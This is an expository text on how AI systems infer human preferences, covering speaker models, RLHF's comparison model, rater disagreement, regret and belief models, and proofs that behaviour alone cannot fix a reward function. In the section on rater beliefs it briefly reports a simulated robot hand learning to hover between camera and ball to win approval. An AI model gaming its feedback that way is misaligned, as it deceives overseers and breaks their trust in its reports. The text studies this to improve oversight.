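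The experimental evidence for the literal assumption is stronger. Milli and Dragan reanalysed data from 60 people who had moved a character across a grid to a goal. Each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. These teachers often crossed several safe colours, or looped over safe tiles, to show the learner which colours were safe.

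As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot paired with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot paired with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when both were paired with people who were teaching, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot used a respected psychological model with settings chosen to match these same demonstrations, and it easily beat the literal robot when simulated teachers followed that model.

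Part of the explanation is that people differ. The literal model fitted 30% of the teachers better than the pedagogic model did. Simulating this mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten points, to 90%, and hardly changed the literal robot's. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have outperformed the literal one, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify. Their participants gave demonstrations, so the result may not hold for speech, and the human teachers in the shape-collecting game did get better results from the pragmatic program.

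A half-and-half mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' steps far better than either model alone, but a robot that used the mixture was no better at inferring the reward. Milli and Dragan prove that a model which predicts behaviour better can even lead to worse inferences. In their nine-observation example, the better model matches the observed frequencies exactly. It leads to worse inferences because the prior treats two preferences as equally common when one is twice as common as the other, and the worse model's error happens to compensate. With the right prior, the exact model would have led to better inferences. The proof therefore matters less to someone who could get the whole model right than to someone improving one part of a model that is wrong elsewhere, which is the usual situation.

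### Why the whole policy matters

When people adapt to the system that is interpreting them, the likelihood of an action depends on what the person would have done under every other goal. That depends on how they expect the system to respond, and the system's response depends on the likelihood it assumes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this dependence on the person's entire policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. They resolve this circularity in much the same way as the Rational Speech Acts model, by starting from a person who ignores the system.

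In their block-building example, one shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Every correct block earns a point and every wrong one loses a point. The human places a block, and then the robot does. When a naive robot, which assumes the human ignores it, sees a block placed at the side, it raises its probability for the first shape from 0.25 to only 0.40.

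Suppose the human anticipates this naive robot, which chooses its own block with some noise (β = 1). If the human wants the second shape and starts at the side, the robot remains unsure, and the pair can expect to earn 1.20. If the human starts on top, the robot can identify the shape, and they can expect 1.76, so starting on top is better. A human who wants the first shape should still start at the side, which earns an expected 0.80, while starting on top loses an expected 0.24. A pragmatic robot that assumes the human reasons this way and always chooses the better start becomes certain of the first shape when it sees a block at the side.

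Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies when each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The second condition holds here because the second shape can be built in either order. That condition fails in the game of paperclips and staples, where the human had to give up 0.04 in reward to send the right message.

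If the human is ignoring the robot, the correct probability is still 0.40, and the pragmatic robot is certain of something that is false 60% of the time. Milli and Dragan warned about this fragility. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that a pragmatic robot leaves the human more in control, however accurate its model of people is. The human can get it to build either shape by choosing the right first move, which is not always possible with a naive robot. This is a good argument when the user has time to learn how the robot responds, but a weaker one for a stranger's first request. The examples are also calculations that nobody has yet tested on people.

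### Polite, persuasive and dishonest speakers

All the speakers so far wanted to help the listener act well. The guests who accepted tea to please their host had another aim. A standard model of polite speech adds the listener's feelings to the speaker's reward, and Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, give its formulas. The simpler version is

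S₁(u | s, φ) ∝ exp(β × (φ log L₀(s | u) + (1 − φ) × E[V(s) | u]))

where s is what the speaker really thinks, V(s) is how pleasant it would be for the listener to believe s, and φ is the weight on being informative.

Suppose a friend thinks a cake deserves either one star or five, the baker considers both equally likely, and V is the number of stars. The friend can call the cake "terrible", "edible" or "delicious", where "edible" is true of both cakes. If the friend cares only about being informative, "edible" leaves the odds even. If φ is 0.5 and β is 1, the friend calls a one-star cake "edible" 66% of the time and a five-star cake "edible" only 21% of the time, so a baker who hears "edible" should be 76% sure the cake was bad. A listener who doesn't know how polite the friend is has to infer φ and s together, and from a single remark the listener may not be able to tell a kind person with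 a low opinion from a blunt person with a middling one.

In the full model, the speaker also cares about seeming honest or kind. Erica Yoon and colleagues fitted this model to people's choices in 2020. When people had to be both informative and kind about bad work, they used indirect phrases such as "not amazing", which spare the listener's feelings without fully hiding the truth.

At φ = 0, the speaker's words don't depend on what they think, so the words carry no information about it. A sensible model would set φ = 0 for someone who declares at gunpoint that they are happy. Other lies do depend on the truth, and a system can partly undo them. If a user always doubles their complaints on a scale of 0 to 10, the system can halve them, though it can't distinguish between complaints that were really above 5, which are all reported as 10. This correction stops working if the user notices it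 and starts multiplying by four instead.

Murthy and colleagues also mention persuasion among the aims that researchers have built into such models. A persuasive speaker chooses the strongest argument available, so a weak argument can be evidence against their case. If an employee asks for a business-class ticket and the only reason they give is that the food is better, they probably don't have a stronger reason, such as a bad back.

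An assistance game leaves out most of these motives because the human and the robot share a reward, so the human gains nothing by deceiving the robot. Two flatmates with one thermostat do not share a reward, and each has a reason to exaggerate how cold or hot they feel. If a designer applies the one-person model to each flatmate separately, the observation model will be wrong for both.

### Language models as speaker models

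These models require a list of everything the speaker could have said, which is easy to write for a task about mushrooms but impractical for ordinary conversation. A language model may help, because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. A designer could describe a preference to it ("this user wants a cheap, quiet room"), get the probability of the user's actual words, and repeat this for each other candidate preference. Synonyms would distort the inference less than they do in a handwritten list. If people with different preferences choose between "cheap" and "inexpensive" in the same proportions, the choice of word cancels out of the likelihood ratio.

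Lin and colleagues built an early version for their flight game. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to score how well an utterance fitted each set of preferences. They still had to approximate the other things a speaker could have said with a fixed set of short phrases from their data. Their system also had to identify which flight an utterance referred to, and was right only 74% of the time. The inferred preferences were noticeably more accurate when they left out the rounds where it was wrong, so some of the error in the inferred preferences came from misunderstanding the sentence.

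When Murthy and colleagues tried to extend the politeness model to open-ended language, smaller language models did not produce alternatives that covered the full range of opinions, and the probabilities the models assigned to those alternatives were hard to use.

Murthy and colleagues tested whether language models speak as people do. They gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same situations as Yoon's participants, with eight possible remarks about a cake, a poem or a presentation, and fitted the politeness model to the answers. When told to be informative or to be kind, the language models shifted in the expected direction, but much further than people did. Across instructions, the weight on being informative followed the human pattern, but the weights on the listener's feelings and the speaker's image did not. With no instructions, the language models leaned heavily towards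 appearing informative, and more so when they reasoned before answering.

These were models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now several generations behind, so the particular weights may be out of date. But if a designer used a model with the same tendencies to supply the likelihoods, the system would overestimate how blunt people are and would probably interpret "not amazing" as mild praise.

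## The comparison model used to train language models

Developers of language models mostly learn what people want by asking them to choose between two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use an observation model called the comparison model to turn these choices into a reward function.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer and outputs a single number r. They use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

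P(A preferred to B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

The comparison model is the noisy-rationality model with two options and β set to 1. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P, where P is the probability the model gives each choice. The loss on a choice is 0.13 if the network scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model built by adding a single-output layer to a language model with 72 billion parameters and training it on one pass through the human comparisons.

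In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the original language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty with weight τ discourages large departures from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward. With τ at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e⁵, or about 148. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this stage can magnify seemingly minor errors in the reward model.

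Unlike the host in the tea example, developers usually keep only the best-fitting reward function instead of a posterior over all of them. The comparison model still supplies the likelihood, and it makes three strong assumptions: all raters share one reward function, the prompt and the two answers contain everything that affects their choices, and raters are equally reliable on every pair with the same difference in reward. Under these assumptions, any disagreement between raters is noise.

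The comparison model remains the default in published research. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), which tested 40 language models as starting points for reward models, calls it the most popular choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) describes it as the most common objective, and the reward models in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026) use it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) notes that the method's formula assumes the same model of the rater.

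The main alternative to the conventional reward model is a generative one, which writes a critique before it judges. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes generative reward models as an emerging alternative, and *RRC* (2026) lists both types as the mainstream options. The usual argument for generative models, as in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), is that producing only a score leaves a language model's ability to write unused. That argument has little to do with describing raters better. Some generative models also learn from raters' choices. The one in *Omni-Reward* (2025) is rewarded for predicting which answer the rater preferred, so whatever distorts the raters' choices also distorts its training.

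Few researchers defend the formula as a description of people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading it as a local approximation to a complex process, useful because it gives a simple loss.

### Raters who want different things

Suppose that 60% of raters gain 1 unit of utility from answer A compared with answer B, and the other 40% lose 5 units. B is better on average by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units. If every rater always votes for the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. To match this figure, the comparison model gives A a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher than B's. More votes make this estimate more precise but don't change its sign, so the language model learns to give answer A.

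*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In its example, a company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to American colleges. Most of the users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money. The hidden context here is family income, but it can also be a passing error of judgement or the instructions a particular rater received.

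A better algorithm could not solve this from the votes alone. If 60% of raters gained 5 from A and 40% lost 1, they would cast the same votes, but average utility would favour A by 2.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank answers by average utility from such comparisons, however many it is given.

Noisier raters would help in the first example. If each rater followed the comparison model with their own utilities, those who gain 1 would pick A 73% of the time and those who lose 5 would pick it less than 1% of the time. A would win 44% of the comparisons, and the fitted model would correctly rank B first. But the model's probability curve flattens for large differences in utility, so strong preferences still get too little weight. If the majority gained 2 from A, A would win 53% of the comparisons, although average utility would still favour B by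 0.8. Halpern and colleagues explain that comparisons can reliably identify the answer with the highest average utility only if the probability of a choice rises linearly with the difference in utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, hidden context does not distort the ranking if it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently. They also constructed a case where hidden context does distort the ranking, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is either double the number or zero, with equal probability, so the average still equals the number. The option at 1 has the highest average utility but wins only 55% of its comparisons (counting ties as half), while an option just below 0.8 wins about 90%. A reward model trained on such comparisons gave its highest scores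 just below 0.8.

When the reward model can give each answer any score and has unlimited data, the best fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its average actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by how often they beat the others. Voting theorists call this ranking method the Borda count.

Under this rule, a third answer can change the order of the other two. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, and a tactful one to a rambling one. The other 40% prefer tactful to rambling, and rambling to blunt. If raters compare only the blunt and tactful answers, the blunt one comes first with 60%. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the blunt answer wins 60% of its comparisons, but the tactful one wins 70% and comes first, because everyone prefers it to the rambling one. The language model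 that wrote the answers has therefore changed the ranking by producing a rambling answer that nobody ranks first.

The majority could restore the blunt answer to first place by lying. If they claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the tactful one, the tactful answer would win only 40% of its comparisons and the rambling answer 50%. The comparison model does not account for this kind of strategic reporting.

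Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice. With honest raters, that rule would put the blunt answer first, since that answer beats each of the others 60 to 40. The rule also removes the minority's votes from the reward model's training data.

Average utility is a debatable target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a system that gave full weight to extreme preferences could serve the people with the most extreme ones. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about fairness might prefer the first. Developers who fit the comparison model to a group whose preferences differ adopt one way of settling such conflicts, often without deciding to.

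### Modelling the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s indicates that the answer's value depends on something the network cannot see. Another version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

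The researchers tested both reward models on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others had judged which was less harmful. The data given to the models did not include which question each rater had answered. The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A cautious variant scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution.

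| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
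| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions alone made the reward model slightly worse at rejecting harmful answers. The improvement came from using them cautiously, and the experiment measured only the reward models' preferences, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them. The method did detect the hidden context. In the mean-and-deviation version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described detection as the method's main use, since developers can treat high variance as a reason to look more closely at their data.

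A distribution shows that raters disagree but not what a particular user wants. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a hidden variable z for each user:

P(A preferred to B | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A, z) − r(B, z)]))

One network infers a distribution over the latent variable z from a few of the user's own comparisons, and another predicts rewards given z. If some users like detailed answers and others like short ones, a single reward function may score both the same, but this model can learn both preferences. On language datasets with conflicting preferences, it predicted users' choices 10–25% more accurately than existing methods. The model needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but it doesn't need personal details such as age or income.

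Personalisation would solve the problem with the college chatbot, because each student could receive different advice, but it does not settle a conflict over a shared outcome, such as the flatmates' thermostat. Poddar and colleagues found that their learned rewards differed widely in scale between users, because comparisons do not determine the scale. They therefore replaced each reward with the predicted probability that the user would prefer that option to others. This makes the numbers comparable between users, but mostly by ignoring how much each user cares.

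Collecting more data from each rater would help identify their preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater is not enough to distinguish a group with no preference from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the mix of preferences under certain conditions. The time people take to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

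### What a rater is scoring

Even a single rater with stable preferences may not be judging the quantity in the formula. Researchers usually assume that people comparing short clips of a robot or a game add up the rewards within each clip, a sum called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2023), with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the crash has not happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

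Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call regret. When actions have predictable results,

regret(clip) = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(clip 2) − regret(clip 1)]))

V is the total reward that someone acting perfectly could still earn from a given state. Suppose a van starts five steps from its destination and loses 1 point for each step until it arrives. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the destination and ends three away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another, it takes two steps in the wrong direction and ends seven away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial return is −2 in both clips, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the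 first 98% of the time.

The assumption also affects what a system can learn. Adding the same amount to every step's reward does not change the difference in partial return between two clips of equal length. A system that assumes partial return therefore cannot distinguish a penalty of 1 point per step, which makes the van hurry, from a bonus of 1 point per step, which makes it avoid arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons would reveal the optimal behaviour if people followed the regret model, but not always if they followed partial return.

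To find out which model people follow, Knox and colleagues taught participants the rules and rewards of a delivery game and asked them to compare clips of it. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people made, so regret described the choices better than partial return did, but still weakly. With small samples, the regret model more often led to near-optimal behaviour. With larger samples, both models did well, although the researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the partial-return model.

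For a single complete answer to a prompt, the choice between these models may not matter. Knox and colleagues note that the models are equivalent when both clips start in the same state, have predictable transitions and end the task. They can differ when raters judge one turn of a longer conversation or a few steps of an agent's work, because the raters' choice then depends on what they expect to happen next. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when the task is beyond their ability.

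### What a rater believes happened

Raters can also be wrong about what they are judging. In an early RLHF experiment, raters watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but raters thought it had grasped the ball and approved, so the robot learned to put its hand there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar risk with text, where a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

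Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the rater believed had happened. They describe behaviour by a list of features and assume that its value is a weighted sum of them. If λ is the vector of features the behaviour really has, ε the vector the rater believes it has, and R the value of each feature to the rater, then

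true value = λ · R

rater's feedback = ε · R

A system given ε can infer R from the feedback and then use λ to calculate the true value. Suppose the features are "near the ball" and "holding the ball", and the rater gives the misleading video 10 points. The rater believes both features are present, so their values add up to 10, but this rating alone doesn't determine how much each is worth. If the rater then sees the hand from the side, recognises that it is only near the ball and gives 0 points, the system can infer that being near the ball is worth 0 and holding it is worth 10.

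The second video matters because it separates two features that the rater had believed were present together. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the value of every possible behaviour if each combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of the combinations the rater believes are present in the various observations. The rater can be wrong about many cases, provided that the system correctly models their errors.

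Nobody has a complete list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré also prove that a weaker condition is enough. The assumed model of beliefs can differ from the true one if it can represent every pattern of values and feedback that the true one allows, and the feedback leaves no ambiguity within the assumed model. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model, in the hope that a linear function can translate these into human concepts. The paper is purely theoretical. A practical system would also need to know what each rater believed about each observation, and an error there would again credit the wrong behaviour.

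### Giving less weight to biased choices

Some errors in people's comparisons are predictable from the content of the answers. In a well-known experiment, people read that Linda is outspoken and concerned about discrimination, and most judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on such judgements would learn to score the wrong answer higher.

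In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Tiffany Horter, Andrew Markham and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the probability D that bias influenced a rater's choice, and set β for that choice to

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β changes around it. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with D = 0.8 gets a β of about 0.05, and one with D = 0.2 gets about 0.95. The estimate depends on which answer the rater chose, so someone who avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps their full influence.

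A test of this used about 29,000 questions that tend to provoke biased answers, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. As with the smoker who wants to quit, no fixed β can reverse the inferred preference. A β that varies can reverse it if votes for the correct answer have more than three times the β of votes for the biased one.

After training with the variable β, a small language model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. On a second dataset, it scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% with a fixed β. However, that test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the original model was not statistically significant.

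The results depended heavily on how accurately the language model judged bias. It identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time on the main dataset. Training with the variable β beat training with a fixed β by more than 80 percentage points for types of bias where the judge's accuracy was above 85%, but the gain was at most 1 point where its accuracy was below 55%. The judge therefore supplied much of the information about the correct answers, and it could have labelled many of the pairs without any raters.

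The method also differs from the Bayesian approach, in which β must be set before the choice is known. If the correct answer is worth 1 more than the biased one, a β of 0.95 implies that a rater picks the correct answer with probability 72%, and a β of 0.05 implies that a rater picks the biased one with probability 49%. These add up to 121%, so they cannot both be likelihoods from one observation model. β is better understood as a rule for how much to trust each vote.

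Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer. They defend doing so for biases that psychologists have long studied, and their questions came with an answer key or a measure of bias. Most comparisons of chatbot answers have neither. A rater who prefers the warmer of two answers may be making a mistake or may just like warmth.

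## Why behaviour alone cannot tell preferences from mistakes

More comparisons from the same rater would not show whether they like warmth or overrate it, because they would keep choosing the warmer answer in either case. To test whether a much wider record of what the rater says and does would settle the question, Christiano supposed that the record was complete.

### The easy goal inference problem

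Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" gives an AI unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table includes what the person would buy, tell a friend or answer under questioning, so the AI can predict everything they do. The AI must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano considers this problem wide open, and thinks it would be very hard even if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

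An AI that copied the table would only match the person. To do better, it must depart from the table in some places, and a model of the person's mistakes determines which. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Researchers usually choose between models by how accurately they predict, but accuracy cannot distinguish two error models that predict the same table and differ in which entries they classify as mistakes.

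Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if he could get a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about his health or expect to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations, and so does the theory that he is addicted to something he does not value. If Bob says he wishes he had never started, the AI still has to decide whether to believe him. Steinhardt and Evans write that people choose between such theories using their experience of addiction and their insight into what others value, knowledge that is hard to turn into formal assumptions.

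Christiano allows an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is about right. He doubts that the exception extends to designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that a principled theory of what the human brain optimises would help, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue.

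### Ninety-nine boring days

Real records of behaviour are incomplete, so the system that predicts them best may be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A system that correctly infers the goal can predict all of them, but small errors about how the tasks lead to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99%.

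The same can happen when the systems give probabilities and are scored by a penalty of −log P for each action, where P is the probability they gave it. Suppose the mistaken system gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day. Its penalty is 0.01 on each of the first 99 days and 4.6 on the last, or 5.6 in total. A system that has the right goal but is uncertain about the person's routine, and so gives each action they take a probability of 94%, scores worse, with a total penalty of 6.2.

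One objection is that real life is more detailed than this example. A student revising for an exam chooses topics and times that fit the exam, so a system that takes the exam into account should predict those details better. Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable but point to language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet models with built-in tree structure predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple sequence. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function. But a designer needs some idea of the reward function to choose those predictions, just as singling out day 100 requires already suspecting that the person has a goal.

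Christiano's table would solve this problem because it includes days on which someone offers the person a shortcut, and a person who loved the boring task would turn the shortcut down. The table does not solve the problem of Bob, who smokes in every situation.

### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that Bob's case is typical. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is the planner, which turns any reward function into a policy, a rule giving an action for every situation. Like Christiano, they suppose that the AI knows the person's whole policy π. A pair is compatible with the policy if

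p(R) = π

The AI's task is to find a good pair of planner and reward function among those compatible with the observed policy. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π satisfies this for every R. Observing the policy therefore rules out no reward function.

Suppose a guest drinks coffee at home and accepts tea when visiting. These pairs are all compatible with that behaviour:

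| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant maximising this reward would choose for the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best drink, but accepts tea out of politeness when visiting | Coffee is good | Coffee everywhere |
| Always picks the best drink | Coffee is good at home, tea is good on visits | Coffee at home, tea on visits |
| Indifferent: behaves this way whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
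| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the guest does, 0 for anything else | Whatever the guest would choose |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the guest does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the guest would choose |
| Picks the worst drink, but accepts tea out of politeness when visiting | Coffee is bad | Tea everywhere |

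Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. They define the negative of a planner p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so the last row, which negates both the planner and the reward in the first row, gives (−p)(−R) = p(R), the original behaviour.

The consequence for Bayesian value learning is that the likelihood is missing a term. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is a sum over planners:

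P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Computing the likelihood of a behaviour given a preference requires a prior P(p) over planners. Suppose a guest always takes coffee when offered coffee or tea. Suppose also that there are only two possible planners, one that picks the preferred drink and one that picks the other. The likelihood of this behaviour is P(picks preferred) if the guest prefers coffee and P(picks other) if the guest prefers tea. If the prior gives these planners 99% and 1%, the behaviour favours a preference for coffee by 99 to 1. If the prior gives them equal probability, the behaviour is no evidence either way.

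Observing more cups does not help. In the earlier tea calculations, the observation model was fixed and each cup was separate evidence, so the likelihood ratios multiplied. Here the same planner accounts for every cup, so the odds are the same after a thousand cups as after one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to an AI that doesn't know a person's reward function. The theorem shows that whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible regret. For example, an AI might have to pick one of two options for someone, knowing only that one is worth 1 to them and the other −1. Picking the wrong option gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1, and no other strategy guarantees a lower average.

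### Theorems that take the planner as given

Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in IRL. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but this is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of outcomes either. Other ambiguities disappear once the AI has watched an optimal agent in enough different environments. More observation doesn't remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann found, because their proof already assumes the AI knows what the person would do in every situation.

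Economists have met related problems. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. By their count, in an environment with ten states and two actions, a person's choice probabilities supply 10 independent numbers, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind them involve 211. They also give a trivial reward function that always fits:

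r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

If someone takes coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, setting each drink's reward to the natural log of its probability gives coffee −0.11 and tea −2.30. The noisy-rationality formula with β = 1 turns these rewards back into 90% and 10%. The formula and this reward function together are a noisy version of the greedy pair, because every state has the same future value under this reward function and only the immediate reward affects the choice.

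The trivial reward fails when the environment changes. Suppose a woman walks to a bus stop every morning to get to work. Under the trivial reward, the walk is good in itself, so she would keep walking there even after the bus company moved the route. An observer can use such failures to rule out reward functions. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that watching an agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can identify the rewards up to a constant. Economists more often assume that they know the reward of one action in each state, such as zero for giving up on a serialised story. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the behaviour perfectly, but its rewards will be false.

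If researchers know the reward, they can infer beliefs instead. A study of professional tennis players assumed that servers wanted to win the game, and inferred from their serves how they thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning.

Some purposes don't require knowing the full reward function. Rawat and Rust cite results showing that some predictions about new situations are the same under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* suggests aiming for reward functions that would still lead to desired behaviour if a system optimised them in a different environment.

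Newer work characterises the remaining ambiguity in detail. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the behavioural models most common in IRL, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* covers agents with any form of discounting, including hyperbolic. These theorems assume that a designer has already chosen a planner, or a small family of planners, and establish what the data can identify given that choice. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The claim is correct as long as "alone" means without any assumption about the planner.

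### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose the simplest of the hypotheses that fit the data equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule does not remove the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived.

They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Given a program for any compatible pair, a programmer can produce the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. Given a program for the policy, the programmer can produce each degenerate pair with another short addition, such as "ignore the reward and do this". Writing a and b for the lengths of the additions,

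K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the additions take 20, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,020 bits.

The argument relies on a "reasonable" programming language, in which such additions are short. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the pair we want and every other pair takes pages. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open question. This is a gap in the proof, but a designer cannot exploit it, because building a language that favours the right pair would require knowing the right pair.

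Reversing both the planner and the reward function also makes the description only slightly longer, so simplicity cannot reliably separate what a person wants from its exact opposite. Similarly, an engineer may describe a system as minimising a cost function where an economist would describe it as maximising a utility function, and the two descriptions are about the same length. The difference matters when someone mistakes the cost function for a utility function and tries to increase it.

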